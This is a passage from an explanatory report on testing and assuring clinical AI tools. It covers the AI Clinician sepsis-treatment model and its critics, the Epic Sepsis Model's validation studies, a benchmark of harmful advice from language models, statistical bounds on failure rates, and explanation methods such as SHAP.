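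The developers divided each record into four-hour windows and described each window by 48 features, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the fluid and vasopressors given. A clustering algorithm grouped similar windows into 750 patient states. The developers combined five bands of fluid volume with five of vasopressor dose to define 25 possible actions. For each state and action, they estimated from the records how likely a patient was to move to each of the other states, survive or die. They assigned 100 points for survival to 90 days and −100 for death.

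An algorithm used these estimates to calculate a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total number of points for a patient in state s who receives action a now and the best available treatment afterwards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient moves next to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which in the original model was zero until the patient survived or died. In each state, the model recommends the action with the highest Q.

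The finished policy is a table of 750 recommendations, short enough to print, but it is opaque to doctors. Its states are statistical clusters with no clinical names, and a high Q value does not explain the dose in medical terms. On average, the model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from 128 other American hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the model would have given vasopressors 30% of the time. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes criticism that the model's advice often differs from bedside clinicians' best understanding.

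Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the model's design, which summarises patient data in four-hour windows, could produce dangerous advice. Within one window, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the model could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), accepted in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes.

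Jeter and colleagues also objected that the model was rewarded only for eventual survival, not for keeping blood pressure adequate. They built their own version and published the chart of one patient, for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model and a hand-picked patient. Jeter's version used one-hour windows and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues also defended rewarding only survival, citing trials in which improving a short-term measure, such as urine output, led to worse survival. They were right that one chart cannot show how often the AI Clinician gives dangerous advice, but they had not measured this themselves.

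### Four hazardous scenarios

Three of the original developers later helped measure it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) consulted clinical experts and the literature to define four scenarios in which a patient probably received too little or too much of one or both treatments. They followed AMLAS, a method for tracing hazards in the care setting to requirements for the model.

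The scenarios use two measurements, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. The table's last column shows how often clinicians made the flagged decision when a patient was in the condition described.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Flagged decision | Clinicians' record |
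|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL an hour or less | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Excessive vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Fluid withheld | Arterial pressure 55 or less and venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Excessive fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

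The original AI Clinician made fewer flagged decisions than the clinicians in three scenarios. For withheld fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each flagged decision in the records. In the formula for Q, the penalty makes R negative immediately instead of leaving it at zero until the end. This partly answers the criticism that the model ignored blood pressure in the short term.

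Clinicians made a flagged decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The original model did so at 20,079 and the retrained model at 18,929, or 1.9%. The clinicians' counts in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have met two definitions, or one of the figures may be wrong. Neither explanation would affect the comparison between the two models.

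Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained model made 12% fewer flagged decisions than clinicians. More than half of that improvement was already present before retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 flagged decisions, about 6% of the original model's total. The counts also come from the data used for training, so they do not show how often the retrained model would give such advice for new patients.

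The four scenarios would not cover the hazard that Jia and colleagues studied, a sudden change in dose, because each describes a single moment and detecting a change requires comparing two moments. A vasopressor dose could jump from zero to 0.6 µg/kg/min without meeting any of the four definitions. A tool like the AI Clinician therefore needs safety requirements for changes in dose as well as for dangerous doses.

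### Penalties and hard limits

A penalty lowers the value of a flagged action, but the model still picks whichever action has the highest value. Suppose that in some state the model assigns 80 points to leaving low blood pressure untreated and 45 to the best alternative. A penalty of 30 lowers the first value to 50, so the model still recommends no treatment. If the alternative had been worth 60, the penalty would have changed the recommendation.

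Grouping patients into states weakens the penalty further. If the retrained model kept the original 750 states, it would give the same recommendation to everyone in a state, including some patients whose pressure was just below 55 and others just above it. If only a third of the untreated patients in a state had a pressure below 55, the average penalty there would be 10 points instead of 30. The model also learns the penalty only from flagged decisions that clinicians made, so it has few examples to learn from in states where they rarely made one.

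A much larger penalty would have pushed the model towards treating everyone in a mixed state, including patients who did not need treatment. Festor and colleagues describe the size of the penalty as an adjustable trade-off between performance and safety.

With a hard limit, the software instead checks the patient's measurements against a rule and removes any forbidden action before the model chooses, or blocks it afterwards. The doctor never sees a recommendation to leave a pressure of 50 untreated, however high the model's value for it. An engineer can test the rule by feeding in every relevant combination of pressure and dose, without understanding how the model reached its values, which is a great advantage when the model is opaque. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, note that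 some automated systems for giving fluid can include such limits on vasopressor dose and total fluid.

The guarantee covers only what the rule describes, and it holds only if the measurements are right. A faulty pressure reading could let a dangerous dose through or block a necessary one. Engineers must also decide what the software should do after blocking an action. If it shows nothing, a busy doctor may take that as advice to do nothing. If it shows the model's next choice, that choice needs its own safety check.

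The developers of the original AI Clinician had already set one hard limit by removing actions that clinicians had rarely taken in a given state. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports that critics of such models have warned that the usual treatments for the sickest patients have consistently poor results, because many of these patients die whatever doctors do. A rare treatment may look better because a few of the patients who received it happened to survive. Without this limit, the model could recommend something dangerous based on a handful of cases.

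Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But removing rare actions does not remove hazardous ones. Clinicians had left low blood pressure untreated at more than half of the data points that fitted the first scenario in the table, so a limit based on rarity would often still allow that choice.

Using both methods is probably most sensible, with hard limits for the few combinations that almost no intensivist would defend and penalties for those that are usually wrong but sometimes right. At A1, a mistaken limit does modest harm because the doctor can still order the blocked dose. At A3, where software adjusts the pump itself, the same limit could withhold a drug the patient needs until someone steps in.

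### Thresholds without agreement, and reasons without a record

Engineers need a threshold to write a hard limit, and doctors do not agree on many of the thresholds in sepsis. Jeter and colleagues use the recommended target for arterial pressure, 65 mmHg. The hazard scenario for untreated low pressure starts at 55 mmHg, so a patient left at 60 for hours would not count as a hazard. Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the original model with clinicians over a range of blood pressure thresholds and got a similar result. This makes the comparison more convincing but does not establish where the limit should be.

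Trials have not settled the matter either. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths. Nguyen and colleagues report that recent trials in well-resourced hospitals found no difference in deaths between giving less and more fluid after the initial treatment. Venous pressure is also a poor measure of whether a patient needs fluid, as the developers acknowledge, but it was the closest measure in the data.

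A team can still ask experts what they would consider unacceptable. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a later simulation for which a panel of intensivists checked that most clinicians would reject the recommendations labelled unsafe. Such agreement is a reasonable basis for a requirement if the team records in the hazard log who agreed and how strongly. A finished product would also need to cover known hazards that the four scenarios leave out, such as giving fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure.

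The other difficulty is that the records seldom show why a doctor did something. Boston's intensive-care doctors left more than half of all episodes of dangerously low pressure untreated, and carelessness is unlikely to explain so many. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were less sick by other measures, so they may have been tolerating it deliberately. Some patients were probably near the end of life and no longer receiving active treatment, even though the team tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage to keep blood flowing to the brain.

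These hidden reasons make the clinicians look more dangerous than they were, so the model looks better in the comparison. In training, they cause the penalty to fall sometimes on good decisions. For the patient with a brain haemorrhage, a hard limit on vasopressors would be worse than a penalty, unless the doctor could record the reason and switch the limit off. That override needs its own entry in the hazard log, because staff may come to use it routinely.

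### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

A model can avoid flagged decisions without helping patients, so the developers also estimated how patients would fare if doctors followed it. Because no doctor had followed the model, the developers based the estimate on patients treated without it, a method called off-policy evaluation.

The developers' method gives each past patient a weight. For every four-hour window, it divides the probability that the model would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that clinicians would choose it, then multiplies the ratios for all the windows. Patients treated much as the model would have treated them get a large weight, while those treated differently get a weight near zero because their records show little about what the model's treatment would have done.

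An average record in the data had about 14 windows. If the doctor and model had an independent 50% chance of agreeing in each window, they would agree throughout for only about one patient in 16,000. In practice, they are more likely to agree on patients who need little treatment, so the estimate may rest heavily on those patients. Jeter and colleagues therefore complain that the model "does not get graded on the tough cases". When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but hardly counts against a model that would have chosen a different treatment.

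Critics of the AI Clinician pointed out that its developers had trained 500 versions of the model, and in most of them a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone scored higher than what the clinicians had done. The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, replied that the score for giving no drugs came only from patients who had received none, who were the healthiest. The AI Clinician could not be scoring well for the same reason, they said, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair defence of their model, but in making it they conceded that the scoring method, off-policy evaluation, can rank an absurd policy above real doctors. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good. The developers themselves called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem" and said the system was nowhere near ready for use with patients.

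The scores from the retraining study need the same caution. The median estimated value was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues expected retraining to lower the score because the penalties now count against it. Neither the drop nor the retrained model's high score shows how patients would fare.

A rough calculation suggests that these scores are a poor guide to how many lives the model would save. If survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, as in the 2018 model, then a policy under which a fraction m of patients die scores about 100 − 200m, ignoring any discount for later rewards. The clinicians' score of 0 would mean that half of their patients died, when about a fifth did. The original model's 99.5 would mean that only one patient in 400 died, which no choice of fluid and vasopressor is likely to achieve in severe sepsis.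 Either the team had changed the scale or the estimates were far from reality.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these methods assume the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, which is rarely true. If experienced doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways the records did not capture, the drug would appear more harmful than it was. Complex cases are another problem. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases.

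### What became of the AI Clinician

The Imperial team took the system into hospitals in a study called XP1, which the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes as a passive evaluation. Off-duty intensive-care doctors assessed the system's advice on batches of patient data with the identities concealed, and the advice could not affect anyone's care.

A second study, XP2, was to run the software in real time at the bedside in four London intensive-care units. The target was 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, according to a website that reproduces the study's registration (Syfrah, 2023). Doctors would say whether the suggested dose seemed too high or too low, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The last question is a useful test of whether the tool could ever move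 above A1. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the registration dates from February 2023 and lists the status as unknown.

In 2025 Imperial and a children's hospital in California were training a system based on this approach for children in intensive care, according to Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025). In May 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still described the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" as a major barrier to their use.

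## Testing the model before it reaches patients

Testers could learn little from past records about whether the AI Clinician's doses would help patients. A tool that predicts a condition is easier to test, because the record usually shows later whether the patient had it. Testers can run an opaque model on patients whose outcomes they know and count its errors. The count shows how often the model is wrong for similar patients but not why, so it is a weak guide to what will happen when the patients, the equipment or the staff's habits change.

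Testers therefore work in stages, each closer to real use than the last. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because independent researchers have tested it many times. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

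### Held-out data

Developers set some records aside before training and test the finished model on them. This shows whether the model has memorised its training cases. But the patients in those records usually come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same equipment, care practices and definition of the condition, so the test will not expose a problem with any of these.

The definition mattered for the first Epic model, a form of logistic regression. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the company's fact sheet put the model's accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83. This measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic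 curve), is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A warning system has to anticipate when sepsis begins, which billing codes record poorly.

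### From sensitivity to alerts on the ward

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (6.6%) of the Michigan stays. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients. It caught 843 of those with sepsis and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, so its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis that it did not flag, was 83%.

Staff who receive an alert need to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It follows from the other three figures:

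PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / [0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934] ≈ 0.12

In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 159 of the 934 others. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even this overstates the benefit, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

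The formula also shows why a PPV from one hospital does not apply to another with a different sepsis rate. If only 2% of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 4%, or 26 flagged patients per true case. Staff also learned little from the absence of an alert. Patient Safety Solutions notes that 95% of unflagged patients at Michigan did not have sepsis, which is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who did not have it.

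A higher threshold would reduce false positives, and Epic replied that this would suit doctors and nurses better. But the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed more at a higher one.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also score well through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a signal that accompanies the condition in the records but will not help in real use. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. An alert based on such an order gives the doctor no new information.

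Researchers can test for this by counting only the scores from before treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation that did so. The first model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Antibiotic orders may not be the only cause of the fall, since the model may have picked up other signs of the doctor's suspicion.

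Held-out data would not have exposed this shortcut, and data from another hospital might not have either, because doctors there also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Someone had to think of the shortcut and design a test for it. A post-hoc explanation that ranked antibiotic orders highly might have led them to suspect it.

### Other hospitals and a new version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses 66 features, so it is harder to follow than a weighted sum. Hospitals can tune it on their own records. Andrew Wong, first author of the 2021 evaluation, led a test of both versions in four American health systems, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The test covered 227,091 hospital encounters after each system had tuned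 the new version and switched it on.

The new version performed better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern United States, and also report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. But their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, so it does not seem fully settled how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions.

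Testing a model at several hospitals shows how well its results generalize. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Results can also depend on equipment. Challen and colleagues describe a system for reading eye scans that worked on images from one scanner but not another until its developers added a step to make the images comparable.

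The comparison also showed that some patients with sepsis get no usable warning from the model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it gave usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

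Testing a model at more hospitals cannot fix a flawed case definition. All four systems counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually had a culture taken and received antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every clinician missed would therefore count as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools, covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the new version, but the result still matters for hospitals that have not switched.

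### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. Of 200 patients given a 20% risk, about 40 should develop the condition. If only 20 do, the model overestimates the risk and may lead doctors to treat too many people. The AUROC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

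Epic's sepsis score ranges from 0 to 100, but it is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they treated the scores as percentages, the average gap between score and observed rate was about 5 percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis.

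A hospital can correct poor calibration by measuring how often its own patients in each score range had the predicted outcome, and by repeating this if drift makes the results out of date. However, a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Software that gave every patient at Mass General Brigham a 2.9% risk would be right on average but would not help anyone decide whom to treat.

### Results by patient group

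A model can perform well overall but poorly in the patients who matter most. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from the very ill. The AUROC was 0.89 across all patients but 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

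*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston. At the same threshold, the model's second version caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Results were similar for men and women and across racial groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity, except those that matched differences in how common sepsis was.

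Small groups limit what such comparisons can show. The youngest group at Tufts had 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 49%. For the 1,397 obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, but each figure was based on a single patient with sepsis. An assurance team should treat the model as untested in maternity care, whatever its overall result.

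### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients in the intended setting, but clinicians do not see its outputs. This tests the live data feed, including late results and missing values, and shows how many alerts staff would have received and how early. It also avoids a problem in the four-system study, where clinicians saw the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which could then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change.

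Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both analysed periods when the second version was running silently. The table includes their results alongside the others. The studies differ in their patients, thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Setting | Version | Sepsis prevalence | Sensitivity | PPV | Patients flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 evaluation | First | 6.6% | 33% | 12% | 8 |
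| Four health systems | Second, tuned locally | 1.8–6.4% | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Mass General Brigham | Second, trained locally | 2.9% | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tufts | Second, not tuned | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

The new version is clearly better than the first, although most of its alerts are still false. Its PPV at Mass General Brigham looks no better than the first version's at Michigan, but sepsis was less than half as common at Mass General Brigham. At Mass General Brigham's prevalence of 2.9%, the first version's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of between 5% and 6%.

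Counting patients also understates the work, because one patient can trigger many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score, and 24 when they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the four-system study, staff would have had to manage or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. If a nurse took five minutes to check each alert, each case caught would require roughly two to three hours of work.

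Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts caused later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis, to be muted. The result comes from one health system using an untuned model, but any hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its silent trial.

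*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, concludes that methods for running silent trials vary and have not yet been standardised. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. But a silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would have acted on the alerts or whether their patients would have done better.

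### Controlled trials

Researchers can answer both questions with a controlled trial. They randomly assign patients, clinicians or wards to groups with or without the tool and compare the results, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Randomisation helps them distinguish the tool's effects from the many other things that change care.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the Epic model may improve outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts and found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis afterward. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts had saved nobody.

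Few AI medical devices have been tested in trials that measure patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of these measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found registrations through links in FDA documents and would have missed trials that those documents did not mention. However, the gap between the number of devices authorised and the number tested is so large that missed trials are unlikely to explain most of it.

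Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published trials reported a positive main result. But researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, and a positive result does not necessarily mean that patients lived longer or felt better. Each trial also tests one version of a tool in one clinical workflow, and is usually too small to detect rare harms.

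### Harmful advice from language models

A language-model adviser is harder to score than a sepsis alarm because it writes free text, and a reply can cause harm by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such advisers from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice. They altered details to protect patients' identities and selected 100 cases across ten specialties. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items.

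The benchmark listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale, from actions that could cause severe harm if taken to actions that could cause severe harm if omitted. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Language models then matched each answer to the list. Their agreement with physicians was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, about as high as the physicians' agreement with each other.

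In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. The stronger of two sample answers was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, while the weaker was to go ahead with preventive medicines and a slower drip.

Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up, which a doctor may find harder to notice than a bad recommendation. Every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

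Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. But a patient's alternative is usually a doctor. The rates also don't predict how often patients would be injured, because they assume the doctor treats the answer as complete, and the grading often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

The benchmark also uses held-out data. The team published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private, because a developer could train a model on the public answers. To see whether they could detect such training, they gave two models the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern.

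### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every test case. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and the number of cases limits how low anyone can claim it is. If the model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

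(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a tool has no failures in 1,000 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.3%. A hospital system that used it on 100,000 patients a year could therefore see 300 failures. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

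The test cases must also be independent of each other and resemble the patients the tool will be used for. The 1,100 items in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and a model that does badly on one version of a case tends to do badly on the others (the correlation within a case was between 0.5 and 0.85). By the usual correction for clustering, the items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. A perfect result would therefore put an upper bound of roughly 2% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.3% it would give if all 1,100 items were independent.

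Testing a model for rare failures can take longer than the model stays in use. Mass General Brigham recorded 5,832 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that pace, its nine hospitals would need more than two years to collect 30,000 cases, and they would have to start again if the developer changed the model before then. For a dosing error that must almost never happen, a fully tested hard limit on the dose can give stronger assurance than any practical number of error-free cases.

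## What explanations of model outputs can and cannot show

Test results show how often a model is wrong, while explanation methods are meant to show why it gave a particular output. Engineers use these methods before release to check what the model has learned, and clinicians use them to decide whether to follow a recommendation for one patient. The same explanation can be useful to an engineer but not to a clinician, because they differ in what they can do with it. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the wrong input has time to run another test or retrain it. A doctor choosing a dose has only a few minutes and cannot test the model.

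### How the main methods work

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. One widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to each player's contribution. The inputs are treated as the players and the prediction as the winnings (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*).

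Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs, blood pressure and lactate, and predicts these risks:

| Blood pressure | Lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| Low | Normal | 20% |
| Normal | High | 30% |
| Low | High | 60% |

A patient with low pressure and high lactate has a risk of 60%, which is 50 points more than a patient with neither. The share of each input depends on which one changes first. If blood pressure changes first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 40. If lactate changes first, it adds 20 and blood pressure then adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

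Blood pressure: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

Lactate: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

The two values add up to the full 50 points. With 25 inputs, there are more than 33 million combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values.

These numbers are easy to misread. If the blood pressure reading was wrong and the pressure was really normal, the model would predict a risk of 30%, not the 40% a doctor might expect after seeing 20 points for blood pressure. This is because low pressure and high lactate together raise the predicted risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The software would also produce different values for the same prediction if it compared this patient with an average patient instead of a healthy one.

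*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk models in heart surgery, describes another common method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single patient. The review warns that SHAP and LIME both approximate the complex model and can give unstable results.

A heat map applies feature attribution to an image by colouring the areas that most influenced the output. It shows where those areas are but not what the model detected in them. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), heat maps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. A map centred on a staple is a useful warning to engineers, but one centred on the tumour does not confirm that the model detected the tumour, because the model may be responding to something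 irrelevant in the same area.

A counterfactual shows a small change in the inputs that would change the output. If the sepsis model above sent an alert at 50%, a normal value for either input would cancel it, which the Shapley values do not show. But a counterfactual shows only how the model's output would change, not whether the patient's condition would improve. A vasopressor could bring the blood pressure back to normal and cancel the alert without treating the infection.

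Other methods explain by example. They show the doctor past patients whom the model treats as similar, or show the engineer which training cases most affected a prediction.

None of this is necessary if the model is simple enough to read directly, like the six-variable sepsis score. Jia and colleagues caution that even a weighted sum or a decision tree becomes hard to follow when it has too many inputs.

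### What engineers learned about a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues tried several of these methods on a model for weaning patients from mechanical ventilation. These patients have a tube in the windpipe. If staff remove it too early (extubation), they may urgently have to put it back, while waiting too long needlessly prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The model uses American intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. Its safety requirement is that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Like the requirement on sudden changes in vasopressor dose, it contains no number.

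The team compared six types of model. A convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in data, had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They chose the network for its performance and relied on post-hoc explanations to examine it.

They were unsure whether to train it on patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours, since staff might have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient about whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them had wrongly predicted that this patient was ready. To trace the mistake, the team used influence functions, which estimate how the error for a test patient would change if one training patient counted slightly more:

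Influence of z = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a patient, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the model's weights change. H describes the curvature of the average error over all training patients. A positive result means that training patient z worsens the prediction for the test patient. With the formula, engineers don't have to retrain the model once for every patient they want to examine.

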